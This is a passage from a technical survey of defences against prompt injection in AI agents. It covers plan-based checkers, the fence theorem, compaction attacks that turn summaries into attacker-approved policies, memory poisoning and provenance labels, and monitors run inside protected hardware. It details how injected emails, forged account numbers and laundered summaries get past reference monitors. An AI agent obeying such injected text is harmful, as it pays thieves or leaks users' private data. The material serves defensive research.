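Kim and colleagues counted an attack as stopped whenever PFI raised an alert, so the figure of zero successful attacks holds only if users always respond correctly. PFI raised 1.49 alerts per task, compared with 4.11 for an agent that asks about every tool call. They report no false alarms, by which they mean that every alert involved untrusted data in a privileged action. The plumber's real invoice would still set off the same alert as the thief's. Users can also choose "Trust Always" for a source, and PFI remembers the choice. If Alice does this for the plumber's emails and a thief later breaks into the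 plumber's account, PFI will let the false number through without asking her.

### Letting only numbers and choices through

A planner that never learns anything from untrusted text can't do much with that text. Willison allowed one exception, for answers from a fixed set of categories. *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) extended the exception to more types of data. The quarantined agent may pass the privileged agent whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a list that the developer wrote, but no free text. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues built three agents this way.

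- A shopping agent has to take product reviews into account, and any review could be hostile. The quarantined agent turns each review into two numbers, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The privileged agent sees the median of each.
- A scheduling agent arranges meetings by email. The quarantined agent passes on the proposed times as choices from a list. The description of the meeting stays in a variable that the privileged agent can't read.
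- A coding agent repairs bugs that strangers report. The quarantined agent reads the report and passes on only the number of a file and the lines that seem to be at fault.

| Agent | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, restricted types | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, restricted types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
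| Bug repair | 49.7% | 14.6% | 94.3% | 0% |

The restriction didn't reduce the success rate where a few numbers or times contain all the information the agent needs. However, a programmer can't work out what is wrong with a line from its number alone, and the coding agent succeeded less than a third as often as it did without the restriction.

An attacker can still make the quarantined agent return a false value. The median protects the shopping agent only while most reviews are honest, and Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that someone could mislead a stock-trading agent by flooding social media with negative posts. Restricting the output to whole numbers would not block an attacker's bank account number either, and the privileged agent would receive it as a value it may act on.

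The damage from a false value depends on what the value controls. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that collects a month's invoices for the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. An attacker could get a hostile file included, but could have done the same by sending an invoice, so a false yes does little harm. But a false account number can cost Alice the whole payment.

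### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* states that the dual-LLM pattern has no solution for tasks in which the untrusted text specifies the actions. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent told to run a program's tests and fix any that fail. The agent can plan to run the tests, read the errors and change the code, but it can't plan which change to make until it sees the errors, and each change may produce new ones. With a strictly fixed plan, the agent may repeat a failing call forever.

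Standard tests rarely show this weakness. *Trident* (2026), which proposes a three-model design for changing tasks, counts only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks as dependent on the data the agent finds. It introduces a benchmark, ReplanInject, with 45 tasks in banking, office work, team chat and travel. In 43 of them, the injection is in content that determines at least part of the plan, so a defence can't score well by refusing to read that content.

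Several designs from 2026 keep an ordinary agent that reads everything, and use a plan only to check it. In *PlanGuard* (2026), an isolated planner sees the user's request and the tools and lists the calls it expects. Software then compares each call by the working agent with the list:

- If the call matches exactly, it goes ahead.
- If the tool isn't on the list, the software blocks the call.
- If the tool is on the list but the details differ, another model judges whether the call fits the user's request.

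The judging model would usually have to check the false account number, because the planner expects a transfer but can't know which account it should go to. The judging model also reads the working agent's reasoning, which the email may have influenced without making it look wrong.

*ActGuard* (2026) plans only one step ahead. Whenever the agent chooses an action, it also predicts which tools it might need next, before it sees the result. If the result contains an injection and the agent then calls a tool it didn't predict, the mismatch triggers closer inspection. The agent can still adapt, because it isn't limited to the tools it predicted. But the predictions come from the agent's own model, which has processed everything up to that point, so an injection that stays in the context could influence the next prediction as well as the next action.

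These checks give up CaMeL's guarantee that untrusted text can't add an action. According to *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, a general-purpose agent needs to be able to change its plan, and doing so securely is a central challenge. Splitting the work among agents doesn't remove the problem. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), hostile text in a database reaches one agent and then a second agent that uses the first one's answer, so both have to treat what they receive as untrusted.

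### Relative security

Even for agents with fixed plans, developers need a definition of success that allows useful disclosures. Noninterference is too strict for that, and declassification needs someone to write a release policy for each task. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, uses the task itself as the policy, by comparing two agents:

- The real agent runs a fixed plan under a monitor, with a model that may obey text it has read.
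- The reference agent runs the same plan under the same monitor, with a model that never obeys untrusted text.

The real agent is relatively secure if it leaks only what the reference agent could leak too. An attacker can tell two possible values of Alice's secrets apart if the same emails from the attacker produce different visible results. More exactly, then, if an attacker can tell two values apart using the real agent, some set of emails must also let the attacker tell them apart using the reference agent.

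Suppose Alice authorises her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. If an attacker writes "send your calendar" and the assistant obeys, it still counts as secure, because the attacker could have got the same calendar by asking for a meeting. If the injected text also makes the assistant include a password reset code, it does not count as secure, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

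The basic definition misses some leaks. For example, a task might allow the assistant to tell a stranger only whether a guess at Alice's PIN is right. If an injection makes the assistant send the whole PIN, the definition still counts the agent as secure, because for any two PINs, some guess would have distinguished them. Dongol therefore also defines a stricter, "uniform" version that rejects this case.

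### The fence theorem

A fence is a rule in the monitor that withdraws certain tools when the agent reads untrusted content. Dongol's fence theorem states that if, at the first untrusted read, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that injected text can call, then every plan is relatively secure. An injected call can't happen before that read, because the model hasn't yet seen any injected instructions. After it, the monitor silently refuses the call, so the attacker sees exactly what the reference agent would have shown. The same argument proves the uniform version.

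The theorem holds under these conditions:

- Each injection causes a single tool call. If it can run a whole program that alters the plan's stored values, it can put a secret into a message that the plan was going to send anyway.
- The model may obey at any moment, but the schedule can't depend on Alice's secrets or the monitor's replies.
- The attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing or any refusals. The theorem compares only runs in which equally many messages reach the attacker between reads, so it can miss a leak through the number of messages.
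- The task ends. For an agent that runs in an endless loop, the model must not keep obeying injected text forever.
- A trusted interpreter runs the plan, and every tool call and every read of untrusted content goes through the monitor.

The proof assistant Isabelle checked the theorem and the verdicts on 25 small example agents, in about 31,600 lines of proof. Dongol wrote the proofs with the help of Claude Code.

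Suppose Alice's assistant has to read a stranger's email and Alice's bank balance, and its plan includes a step that locks the sending tool. The position of that step in the plan matters a great deal.

| Order of steps | What injected text can send out |
|---|---|
| Email, balance, lock | The balance and anything already in memory |
| Email, lock, balance | Anything already in memory |
| Lock, email, balance | Nothing |

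Locking just before the assistant reads the balance protects the balance, but not the private data the assistant already holds. An assistant that keeps state may still have last week's tax figures, and the model can leak them by following the email's instructions before the lock takes effect.

A fence also stops the assistant from replying to the email. Relative security doesn't reflect this loss because the reference agent is restricted by the same fence, so developers have to measure task completion separately.

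An assistant that handles successive requests must eventually get its tools back. If the monitor returns them while an old email is still in the context, the model can follow instructions in that email. Dongol proves that returning them is safe when a fresh session has cleared everything the model kept from untrusted content. Long-term memory breaks this condition. In SpAIware, an attack on ChatGPT that Johann Rehberger published in 2024, a web page planted an instruction in memory, and every later conversation loaded it. Dongol shows that the fence works again if the monitor treats loading memory as an untrusted read. This would stop Alice's planted note, but her assistant would lose its sending tools at the start of every session unless the harness could identify which notes came from strangers.

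### Approving a tool or an exact call

Approval lets the assistant act after it has read untrusted text. Suppose Alice reads a draft reply and approves it, and the monitor records that the assistant may now send one email. Before the assistant sends her reply, the model follows instructions in a stranger's email and sends out Alice's tax figures instead. The monitor allows this because the approval covers the email tool, not a particular message. Sending the tax figures also uses up the approval, so Alice's reply never goes out.

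If the monitor records the exact recipient and text, it refuses any other message. Dongol proves that this is relatively secure as long as the attacker can't see timing and the model doesn't keep obeying injected instructions forever. An attacker who can time messages can still learn a little. If an injected call tries to send a secret that matches the approved reply, the monitor allows it and the reply arrives one step early, so the attacker learns that the two are the same. This hardly matters for most secrets, but it might if the secret is a yes or no.

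Limiting the number of calls has the same flaw as approving a tool, because the first call uses up the allowance even if untrusted text prompted it. The limit works if the assistant sends its one permitted message before reading any untrusted text.

Dongol also examined small versions of the dual-LLM pattern. In one, the quarantined model reads a stranger's email together with Alice's private notes and drafts a reply. Without tags, the model can copy the notes into the reply, and the plan sends them. With CaMeL-style tags, the monitor blocks that reply, but it also blocks a legitimate one, since both derive from the notes. In another version, the plan sends the stranger a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public and pass the check, but if the answer is corrupted, which number the plan sends can reveal a fact from the notes. CaMeL's strict mode is meant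 to prevent this, but Dongol leaves it for future work.

### Which agents the theorem covers

Relative security covers only leaks. If an injection makes an assistant delete files or pay a thief without revealing anything, the agent can still count as secure, so the theorem doesn't help with the false account. Dongol also leaves out systems with several agents, mistakes by the planner, and tools whose answers depend on what the agent sends them. A search engine run by the attacker is one such tool, because the query may contain Alice's data.

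The guarantee also does not cover agents whose model chooses every call. They have no plan before the first untrusted read, so there is no reference agent to compare them with. This excludes the ordinary case where Alice's assistant reads the plumber's email and then decides what to do, and also the coding agent that must see an error before choosing a repair. To get the guarantee, a developer would have to fix the plan in advance, which works worst for these tasks.

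## Keeping track of who said what across summaries and memory

Permissions, labels and fixed plans all start from the user's request, so they work only if the harness can identify which words are the user's. This is easy within a single turn, because Alice's message arrives through her app, the plumber's email arrives through the mail tool, and the harness stores them under different roles. But a few hours later a summary may have replaced both, and after a few weeks only a note in memory may remain. The reference monitor then still applies its rules correctly, but the text no longer shows who wrote it.

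### When a summary takes the user's place

In a long session the user's requests change, so the rules that Progent drafts from them have to change too. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, tested Progent on sessions with two requests and no attack. The agent completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions when Progent kept the rules from the first request, and in 41 of 60 when Progent wrote new rules for each request.

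Progent reads the latest user message to write new rules, and compaction can change what is stored there. Claude Code and Codex insert the summary into the conversation as a user message, although a model wrote it. Fei and colleagues recorded 100 automatic compactions in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex, and every one inserted the summary this way. The code of eight other harnesses, including Gemini CLI and LangChain, does the same.

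In one of their examples, a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March. One of the transactions contains an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the payment, because a question about spending gives no reason to allow a transfer. The agent's context later fills up and is summarised, and the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. When the user asks the agent to carry on, the policy model reads the summary and writes a rule that allows exactly one transfer, to the attacker's account. The monitor then allows the payment without any malfunction, because it is enforcing the policy it was given.

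The outcome depends on where the summary is stored. When it was stored as a user message, 17 of 30 new policies allowed the attacker's action, but none of 28 did when an identical summary was stored as a tool result. In a larger test on small models, attacks after compaction succeeded in 31 of 100 cases with Progent and 33 of 100 without it, so Progent had become almost useless.

Dabirsiaghi's attacks on coding agents needed a forged user label to make a summary misattribute text. This problem can occur without forgery, because even an accurate summary can end up in the policy model's input where Alice's own words should be.

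A summary does more harm if it keeps the attacker's details, such as an account number, and doesn't mark them as suspicious. Compaction prompts usually ask for exact names and numbers because the agent will need them. In the 918 cases where the summary left the attacker's details out, no policy named them. Policies named the attacker in 7 of 230 cases where the summary contained a warning word such as "injection" or "untrusted", and in 349 of 536 where it didn't. OpenHands tends to list the attacker's transfer as pending work, and policies named the account for 9 of the 11 banking summaries that kept it. Gemini CLI tends to record the transfer as blocked, and policies named the account for 3 of 20.

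Leaving account numbers out of summaries isn't a safe fix, because the policy model may then write a rule that allows a transfer to anyone. In 78 of 410 banking policies, such a rule allowed the attacker's transfer even though the summary had dropped the account number. The agent can recover the number by rereading the poisoned document. It did so and completed the attacker's action in 26 of 80 episodes with these loose policies.

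### A payee the user has already named

A policy based on the user's request should at least protect a payee whom the user has named. Fei and colleagues tested this with a version of the false-account attack. The user gives the landlord's account number and asks what is in a notice. The attacker wrote the notice, which gives a different account number as information and contains no command. After compaction, the user asks the agent to pay this month's rent.

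| Text the policy model reads | GPT-4o writes the policy | GPT-5.5 writes the policy |
|---|---|---|
| The summary | 290 of 320 policies allow the attacker's account (91%) | 189 of 320 (59%) |
| The user's own messages | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

Two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, wrote the summaries. They recorded the notice's account next to the user's, mostly without a warning. When the attacker worded the notice as an instruction instead, both models flagged it in every summary that kept the account, and no policy allowed the payment.

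A live test of Claude Code gave similar results. Its summaries marked injected instructions as declined. But when the attacker reduced the notice to a field labelled "Rent account:", the policy allowed a payment to that account in 4 of 5 sessions.

Agents also act on these policies. GPT-5.4-mini, which was given the summary, paid the attacker in 33 of 80 episodes when the policies were based on the summary. When the policies were based on the user's own messages, it tried to pay 34 times and the monitor blocked every attempt. The agent was misled about as often in both cases, so the protection came entirely from giving the policy model the user's messages instead of the summary.

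### The text-only bound

Fei and colleagues proved a limit on how much a better summarising model can help in any system that receives text without a reliable record of who wrote each part.

Suppose a document gives an account number, and either a genuine landlord or an attacker may have written it. Let *g* be the chance that the system allows a payment to that account if the document is genuine, and *f* the chance if it is forged. Now think of all the tests one could run on the text, such as whether it contains the word "urgent". For each test, compare how often genuine and forged texts pass. The largest gap that any test can produce is the total variation distance, *d*, between the two kinds of text. It is 0 if they are statistically identical and 1 if some test separates them perfectly. The theorem states that

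g − f ≤ d

The bound holds because summarising the text, writing a policy and allowing or refusing the payment together form a test on the text, and no test can have a gap larger than *d*. If *d* is 0.1 and the system accepts 95% of genuine account numbers, it must accept at least 85% of forged ones. If an attacker copies the usual format exactly and picks a plausible number, *d* is 0 and the system must accept both at the same rate. Some system does reach this bound, but building it would require knowing exactly how genuine and forged texts are distributed.

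An injected command is easier to catch than a false account number. Ordinary invoices and notices don't contain orders to an AI, so *d* is large for the command, but invoices normally contain account numbers. A stricter prompt or a more capable policy model can bring a system closer to the limit but can't change the limit itself.

The theorem does not rule out protecting the payee Alice named. Her message and the notice arrived through different channels, and the harness had this information until compaction discarded it. If the policy model reads only Alice's words, it doesn't have to judge the notice.

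### Carrying the user's words across unchanged

Fei and colleagues therefore give the agent and the policy model different inputs. The agent still reads the summary. The policy model reads the user's original messages, which the harness protects as follows:

1. When a message arrives from Alice, the harness numbers it and computes an authentication tag, a short code that depends on the exact text, the number, the session and a secret key. The agent's tools can't read the key.
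2. At compaction, a trusted program copies every tagged message word for word. It computes another tag for the complete list in order.
3. Before the policy model writes new rules, a gate checks all the tags. It also checks that the numbers run from 1 up to the latest message without a gap.
4. If everything matches, the gate passes the messages to the policy model. If anything is wrong, the monitor installs an empty policy, which allows no tool calls.

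Some harnesses save conversations or instructions in files that the agent itself can edit, and later load them as user messages. The tags on the messages stop a hijacked agent from adding a fake message to such a file. The tag on the ordered list stops it from replaying an old approval, which would still carry a valid tag of its own. The count stops an attacker from dropping Alice's last message, which might have been "cancel that payment".

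To test the gate, Fei and colleagues reran 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes in several arrangements.

| Policy model reads | Agent reads | Policies that allow the attacker's details | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as user message | 24 | 7 | 9 |
| Latest message only | Summary as tool result | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| User's messages, through the gate | Summary as user message | 5 | 0 | 13 |
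| User's messages, through the gate | Summary as tool result | 6 | 0 | 19 |
| User's messages, through the gate | User's messages only | 2 | 1 | 26 |
| Original request, no compaction | Full conversation | 8 | 2 | 27 |

With the gate in place, no attack succeeded while the agent read the summary. The only successful attack occurred when the agent worked from the user's messages alone, and the same attack had also worked without compaction. Where a policy still allowed the attacker's details, the user's request had not specified the recipient.

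In this table, moving the summary into a tool result does as well as the gate, but the rent test shows why it isn't enough. In that test, the latest message said only to pay the rent, and a policy based on that message alone left the recipient unrestricted in every session. The earlier message with the landlord's account number must also be kept.

The team also ran eight adaptive attacks on the gate, each on 76 banking conversations. The attacks copied, replayed, reordered or removed messages. In all 608 trials, the policy model received either exactly the user's messages or nothing. OpenAI uses a simpler method in Guardian, the model that reviews actions in Codex. Since 15 October 2026, Guardian has attributed summaries to the assistant instead of the user. A filter that Fei and colleagues built on the same principle worked as well as the gate while everything stayed inside one program,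 but it accepted replayed messages from files that the agent could edit.

The gate adds less than half a millisecond per request, but the tests replayed benchmark sessions, and nobody has yet built the gate into a commercial harness. The gate also treats anything Alice pastes into a message as her own words. If she asks the assistant to pay whatever account is listed on the invoice, her message doesn't specify the payee, so the text-only bound applies again.

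### Notes that keep their origin

Long-term memory has the same problem over a longer period. A FIDES-style label has to survive every time a model rewords or merges a note. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, identifies three ways for an attacker's text to lose its untrusted origin:

- The agent summarises a web page, and the result looks like the agent's own note.
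- A trusted tool returns text that it got from the attacker.
- The attacker plants the same claim in several places, so that it seems well supported.

When the agent stores a note, Louck's system, TMA-NM, decides what the note may be used for, based on the channel the information came through. Information from the user or a trusted tool can support a consequential action, such as a payment. The agent's own notes can inform an answer. Outside content can do neither on its own, though the agent may still mention it together with its source. Anything derived from outside content stays untrusted, including the output of a trusted tool that received untrusted input, so an attacker can't make content trusted by rewording it.

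A rule this strict would prevent Alice from ever using a new supplier's details, so the system needs a way to raise a value's standing. When the assistant proposes a consequential action, the monitor looks at the value that matters, such as the payee:

1. If no untrusted note supports the value, the action goes ahead.
2. If one does, the monitor looks for at least two independent trusted sources that give the same value, such as a company's supplier register and a bank's confirmation service. Ten copies of the attacker's claim count for nothing.
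3. Failing that, the user can approve the action. The approval works once and covers one tool, value and amount, so nobody can swap the payee afterwards.
4. Otherwise, the monitor blocks the action.

Under these rules the assistant couldn't send Alice's invoices to the address in the planted note, because the address came from an email and no trusted source supports it.

Louck tested the design on eight models. Without a defence, plain memory attacks succeeded 84% of the time and attacks that hid the origin 68% of the time. With TMA-NM, none succeeded, and every legitimate action with two trusted sources went through. On Mem0, a commercial memory system that rewrites what it stores, attacks succeeded in 50% of episodes without the defence and in none with it, because the monitor keeps the labels in its own record, which Mem0's rewriting doesn't change.

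Louck didn't measure how often two independent trusted sources exist. A large company may have a supplier register and a bank service. Alice probably has neither for a new plumber, so the third rule would apply and the assistant would ask her.

### Working out which note influenced which

Giving each note the labels of everything the agent had read would extend label creep to memory. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, try to label notes more precisely. Their system signs each memory entry and links it to the earlier entries that were in the context when the agent wrote it. It weights each link from 0 to 1 by how strongly the earlier entry influenced the new one. The new entry takes the least trusted label among the entries whose link weights exceed a threshold.

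The weakness is in estimating the weights. Suppose a model acting as the judge estimates 0.9 after the first rewriting and 30% less after each later one, giving weights of 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the untrusted label survives four rewritings and disappears at the fifth. By default, an entry with no strong link counts as trusted. Ouyang and Hou showed that an attacker could exploit this by getting the agent to save a note without recording its source, by diluting the source's influence, or by having the text rewritten many times. A stricter mode stopped all three attacks, but it also blocked a legitimate action based on a reminder that the user had saved directly, because no earlier entry established that the reminder was trusted.

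Tracking sources more precisely can allow more tasks to be completed. In 13 tests that mixed trusted and untrusted information, a monitor that labelled the whole context as untrusted completed no tasks. MemLineage, which checked each argument of a tool call separately, blocked the attacker's value in all 13 tests and completed 9 of the tasks, sometimes by replacing the attacker's account number with one from a trusted bill. Alice can't use that remedy if her only bill is the email.

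Xu and colleagues, who measured how often small models launder memories, propose a firewall with a simpler rule: each claim in a note has no more authority than its least trusted source, unless the user has confirmed that claim. The firewall compares this authority with the risk of the action. Notes from outside can support a search, but sending, paying, deleting or changing a password requires the user's recorded confirmation for that specific target. If several notes might have supplied a value, the firewall uses the authority of the least trusted one.

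| | MemLineage | TMA-NM | Non-amplification firewall |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides a note's label | Estimated influence of earlier entries | Channel of arrival and least trusted input | Least trusted source of each claim |
| If the origin is missing | Trusted by default, refused in strict mode | Untrusted | Unknown, so too weak for risky actions |
| What lets an outside value be used in a payment | A trusted source for the same value, or the user | Two independent trusted sources, or the user | The user's recorded confirmation |

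Louck also tested an imitation of MemLineage and found that laundering attacks succeeded 47% of the time. In a smaller test, refusing every note of unclear origin cut the success rate of attacks through the agent's own summaries from 78% to zero. But attacks through a trusted tool still worked 74% of the time, because the recorded link led to a tool that really was trusted. Louck designed a rival system and didn't run the original software, so these figures are better evidence about the general approach than about MemLineage itself.

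None of the three designs works if the labels are wrong. When Xu and colleagues removed the source from 20% of the firewall's records, no attack got through, but the share of legitimate actions completed fell to 81%. When they forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. Lowering the risk rating of 10% of the actions let 11.2% of attacks through.

### Showing labels to the model and enforcing them

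A capable model might protect itself if the harness told it which notes came from strangers. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) compared this labelling with enforcement on six models from four companies. Each model worked through 60 simulated sessions as an office assistant that pays invoices and sends reports for twenty invented companies. The user stated 20 details directly, such as payout accounts, and another 15 genuine details came from outside documents. Other documents contained 30 planted items. Motwani ran five variations of this test, for a total of 150 planted items per model.

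Some of the planted items, like Alice's note, were instructions to copy material to an outside address. Others contradicted a detail the user had given. The rest, like the false account, supplied a detail the user had never given. A request that depended on the planted item came 1 to 40 sessions later.

When labels were only shown, each note carried its source and a trust level, and the model could use or ignore the labels. When labels were enforced, the harness also refused to start an action based on an untrusted note and asked the user before using an untrusted value. The simulated user approved every genuine value and mistakenly approved one in ten planted values.

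| Model | Planted items stored | Attack success, no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 53% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 43% | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Without a defence, most of the variation came from what the models stored. All except Llama, which stored everything, were much better at rejecting bluntly worded items than plain statements of fact.

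In all 990 cases where a model had both a trusted and an untrusted note and used one of them, it used the trusted one. The models differed when they had only an untrusted note. Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku acted on it in none of 566 cases, while Terra did in 145 of 214 and Llama in 347 of 349. A developer who relies on visible labels therefore depends on how one model behaves, which an update could change.

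With enforcement, the only successful attacks were those that the simulated user approved. Llama proposed the planted value every time, so its users saw the most approval prompts and had the most chances to make a mistake. If the user approved half of the bad prompts, attacks succeeded 15.3% of the time on Llama and 4.0% on Terra. Attacks never succeeded on the three models that declined to use untrusted notes. Anthropic's experiment with paid professionals suggests that real users may well be more careless than that simulated user.

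Motwani then removed the planted items to see how much the defence interferes with normal work when nobody is attacking. The table shows the share of requests that each model completed correctly without involving the user.

| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced | Approval prompts per 100 requests, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 93% | 86% | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 75% | 86% | 0 |
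| GPT-6 Luna | 95% | 82% | 86% | 1.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 98% | 90% | 86% | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 70% | 86% | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89% | 75% | 86% | 0 |

All six models end up at 86% because the test had 105 requests and 15 genuine details from outside, and each detail required one exchange with the user the first time an action depended on it. Those 15 exchanges equal 14% of the requests. After each exchange, the harness stored the detail as the user's own statement, so it didn't need to be checked again. The number of exchanges therefore depends on how many outside facts the assistant relies on, not on how many requests it handles. With Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku, the model asked an open question. With Llama, the harness usually showed the value and its source and asked for approval, which is less work for the user but easier to approve without checking.

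These results are encouraging, but the attacks were simple templates that didn't adapt to the defence. The simulated user always knew the right answer, and the facts never changed. Motwani treats the attack figures for undefended agents and for visible labels as lower bounds.

### Merging, expiry and repair

Memory systems regularly merge notes on the same subject, which explains why labels hindered the careful models more when the harness only displayed the labels. Suppose Alice has confirmed the plumber's account, and the assistant merges her statement with an older note from an email. The merged note takes the lower trust level, so the next time the assistant needs the account, it finds an untrusted note and asks her again. In Motwani's test, 80 of Gemini's 155 exchanges with the user were about a detail the user had already supplied. Keeping trusted and untrusted notes apart removed these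 repeated questions. It also made the user's instructions safer, because a merge can destroy the trusted note that a model would otherwise have preferred.

Expiry limits how long a planted note can stay in memory and affect the assistant. Untrusted notes in the test disappeared after 20 sessions, but so did genuine details that the assistant hadn't yet needed. With enforcement, the assistant failed to find a detail in 1% to 7% of requests, partly for this reason and partly because some models had never stored it. For Alice, a short limit would suit a delivery time mentioned in an email, but it would work much less well for a plumber she calls once a year, unless she has already confirmed the account.

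A user who discovers a poisoned email will want to remove everything that came from it, including any later notes based on it. Motwani withdrew every poisoned document at the end of each run. Without labels recording where notes came from, 67% to 93% of the planted items that the models had stored were still in memory, but none remained when the notes were labelled.

Motwani didn't measure how many genuine notes were lost. The test labelled notes by session, so a genuine detail saved in the same session as a poisoned document would have been lost too. According to Motwani, *MemSecBench*, a benchmark for memory attacks, found that such losses are the main obstacle to repair. More precise links between notes, as in MemLineage, would save more of the genuine ones, but a link the system missed would leave some poisoned notes in place.

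Repair also needs evidence of what happened. MemLineage never erases the record of an entry. It marks the entry as deleted by adding a signed marker to an append-only log, so an attacker can't quietly remove the traces. Deleting a note doesn't undo its effects. If the assistant has already paid the thief, Alice needs her bank's help to try to recover the money.

### When the trusted source is wrong

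Provenance shows where a claim came from, not whether it is true. If Alice has marked the plumber as a trusted source and a thief breaks into the plumber's email, the agent also treats the thief's account number as trusted. PFI's "Trust Always" option had the same problem.

Louck requires two independent sources partly to limit this danger. In tests, a single compromised source never got an attacker's value accepted. Two independent compromised sources did so in 67% of cases, and requiring three sources reduced this to zero. When two compromised sources depended on the same provider, a monitor that recognised this counted them as one and blocked the attack.

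Louck's monitor, however, looks for a second source only when an untrusted note supports the value. If a trusted tool supplies the wrong account number, no untrusted note is involved, and the first rule lets the payment through. Louck names a fully compromised trusted tool as the main remaining risk. Developers could require two sources for every large payment, whatever the label, but users would then have to answer more questions.

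The user can also turn a false detail into a trusted one by repeating it. If the assistant asks Alice for the plumber's account number, the easiest place for her to find it is the thief's email. If she copies it from there, the harness stores it as her own statement. Fei's gate will then keep it in every summary, and in a system like Motwani's it will outrank any note from outside and never expire.

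## Running the software checks inside protected hardware

On an ordinary rented server, whoever controls the hypervisor can change a reference monitor's rules, for example by adding a thief to Alice's list of payees. Running the monitor in a trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents this. The monitor is still needed because the TEE can't decide what the agent inside it may send out.

### What each layer gives the other

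Anderson required a monitor to be tamperproof, but whether it is depends on who might tamper with it. *Causality Laundering* (2026) calls its monitor tamperproof because it runs in a separate process from the model. A hijacked agent can't change rules held in another process, but whoever controls the machine can. The machine-checked proofs for the monitor in *Agenra* (2026) hold only if something else protects the monitor from modification. The fence theorem likewise assumes that a trusted interpreter runs the plan. On a rented server, a TEE can make these assumptions reasonable.

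The TEE has to protect everything the monitor relies on, including its rules, the list of payees, the labels on stored notes, Alice's past approvals and any secret keys. If the developer protects the monitor's code but leaves the labels in an ordinary database, the operator can relabel a stranger's note as Alice's, and the monitor will act on the new label.

Anderson also required that the system always invoke the monitor. A TEE around a whole virtual machine doesn't ensure this, because the agent and the monitor are both inside it. An agent that can run commands might switch the monitor off, so a second boundary has to separate the two. Protected hardware doesn't help meet his requirement that the monitor be small enough to analyse completely, and a confidential virtual machine usually contains an entire operating system.

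### Omega's three levels

Omega, which Bodea and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich and INESC-ID in Lisbon published in December 2025, is designed with both boundaries. It puts many agents in one confidential virtual machine and uses a feature of AMD's processors to divide that machine into privilege levels. Code at a lower level can't access the memory of a higher one.

| Privilege level | What runs there | What it does |
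|---|---|---|
| Highest | Trusted monitor | Measures the software at start-up and sets the memory permissions of the other levels |
| Middle | Platform and orchestrator | Control the network, storage and GPU, start agents, and check their calls against the policy |
| Lowest | Agents and language model | Read untrusted text and propose actions |

The policy engine in the orchestrator is the reference monitor in Anderson's sense. The trusted monitor sits one level above it and, despite its name, does not fill that role.

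Giving each agent its own confidential virtual machine would be simpler, but each machine takes about 18 seconds to start, and AMD's chips support only about 500 per server.

Omega's policies combine conditions on the destination of a call, the function and its arguments. A rule for paying the plumber might look like this, in slightly simplified form:

```
payees := ["plumber's account number"]
allow :- endpointIs("bank") ∧ functionIs("transfer")
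         ∧ isInList(argVal("account"), payees)
         ∧ le(numCalls("transfer"), 1)
```

The last condition limits the number of transfers, which Progent's rules for single calls could not do. Another condition, `userAllows`, prompts the user for approval. The developer can write a policy as a template and leave Alice to fill in values such as account numbers. The engine blocks any tool that no rule allows.

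Suppose Alice asks for the plumber's bill to be paid, and her mailbox also contains the stranger's email about her tax folder.

1. Alice's phone checks the evidence about the platform and its GPU, agrees an encryption key with the platform, and sends her request and policy. It needs to do this check only once.
2. The orchestrator fetches the agent, the model and the developer's policy from a registry, measures them, and starts the agent at the lowest level.
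3. The agent searches her mail. After reading the stranger's email, the model produces a call that would send the tax folder to an outside address.
4. The agent has no network access of its own, so it has to pass the call to the orchestrator. The policy engine finds no rule that allows it and returns an error.
5. The model returns to the bill and proposes a transfer to the plumber's account. All the conditions hold, so the platform sends the call to the bank over an encrypted connection.
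6. Alice receives the answer, a log of the calls and decisions, and a signed report that covers her request, the policies, the agent, the model and the answer.

The report lets Alice confirm afterwards that the right policy was in force. Bodea and colleagues used the automated prover Tamarin to verify that a valid report can come only from a genuine Omega system with the reported configuration, assuming that the hardware's attestation is sound. Measuring the platform takes 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6, but Omega can reuse those results. Each new request and answer adds about 0.2 seconds.

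### How far Omega's tests go

Bodea and colleagues adapted MCPSecBench, a benchmark of attacks on agents' tools. The injected text was meant to make agents leak files, repeat a purchase, open forbidden files, use privileged tools or change the amount of a payment. With the model GPT-OSS-120B, each kind of attack succeeded at least 90% of the time without a policy and never with one.

The team wrote the attacks and a policy to match each one, so the zeros show that the engine enforces its rules, but not that developers will write the right rules for attacks they haven't seen. The zero for changed payments also depends on the user noticing the wrong amount and refusing.

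Stopping an attack doesn't always rescue the task. The table shows how often the agent made the correct tool call.

| Model | No attack | Attack, no policy | Attack, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99% | 71.2% | 81% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87% | 63% | 69% |
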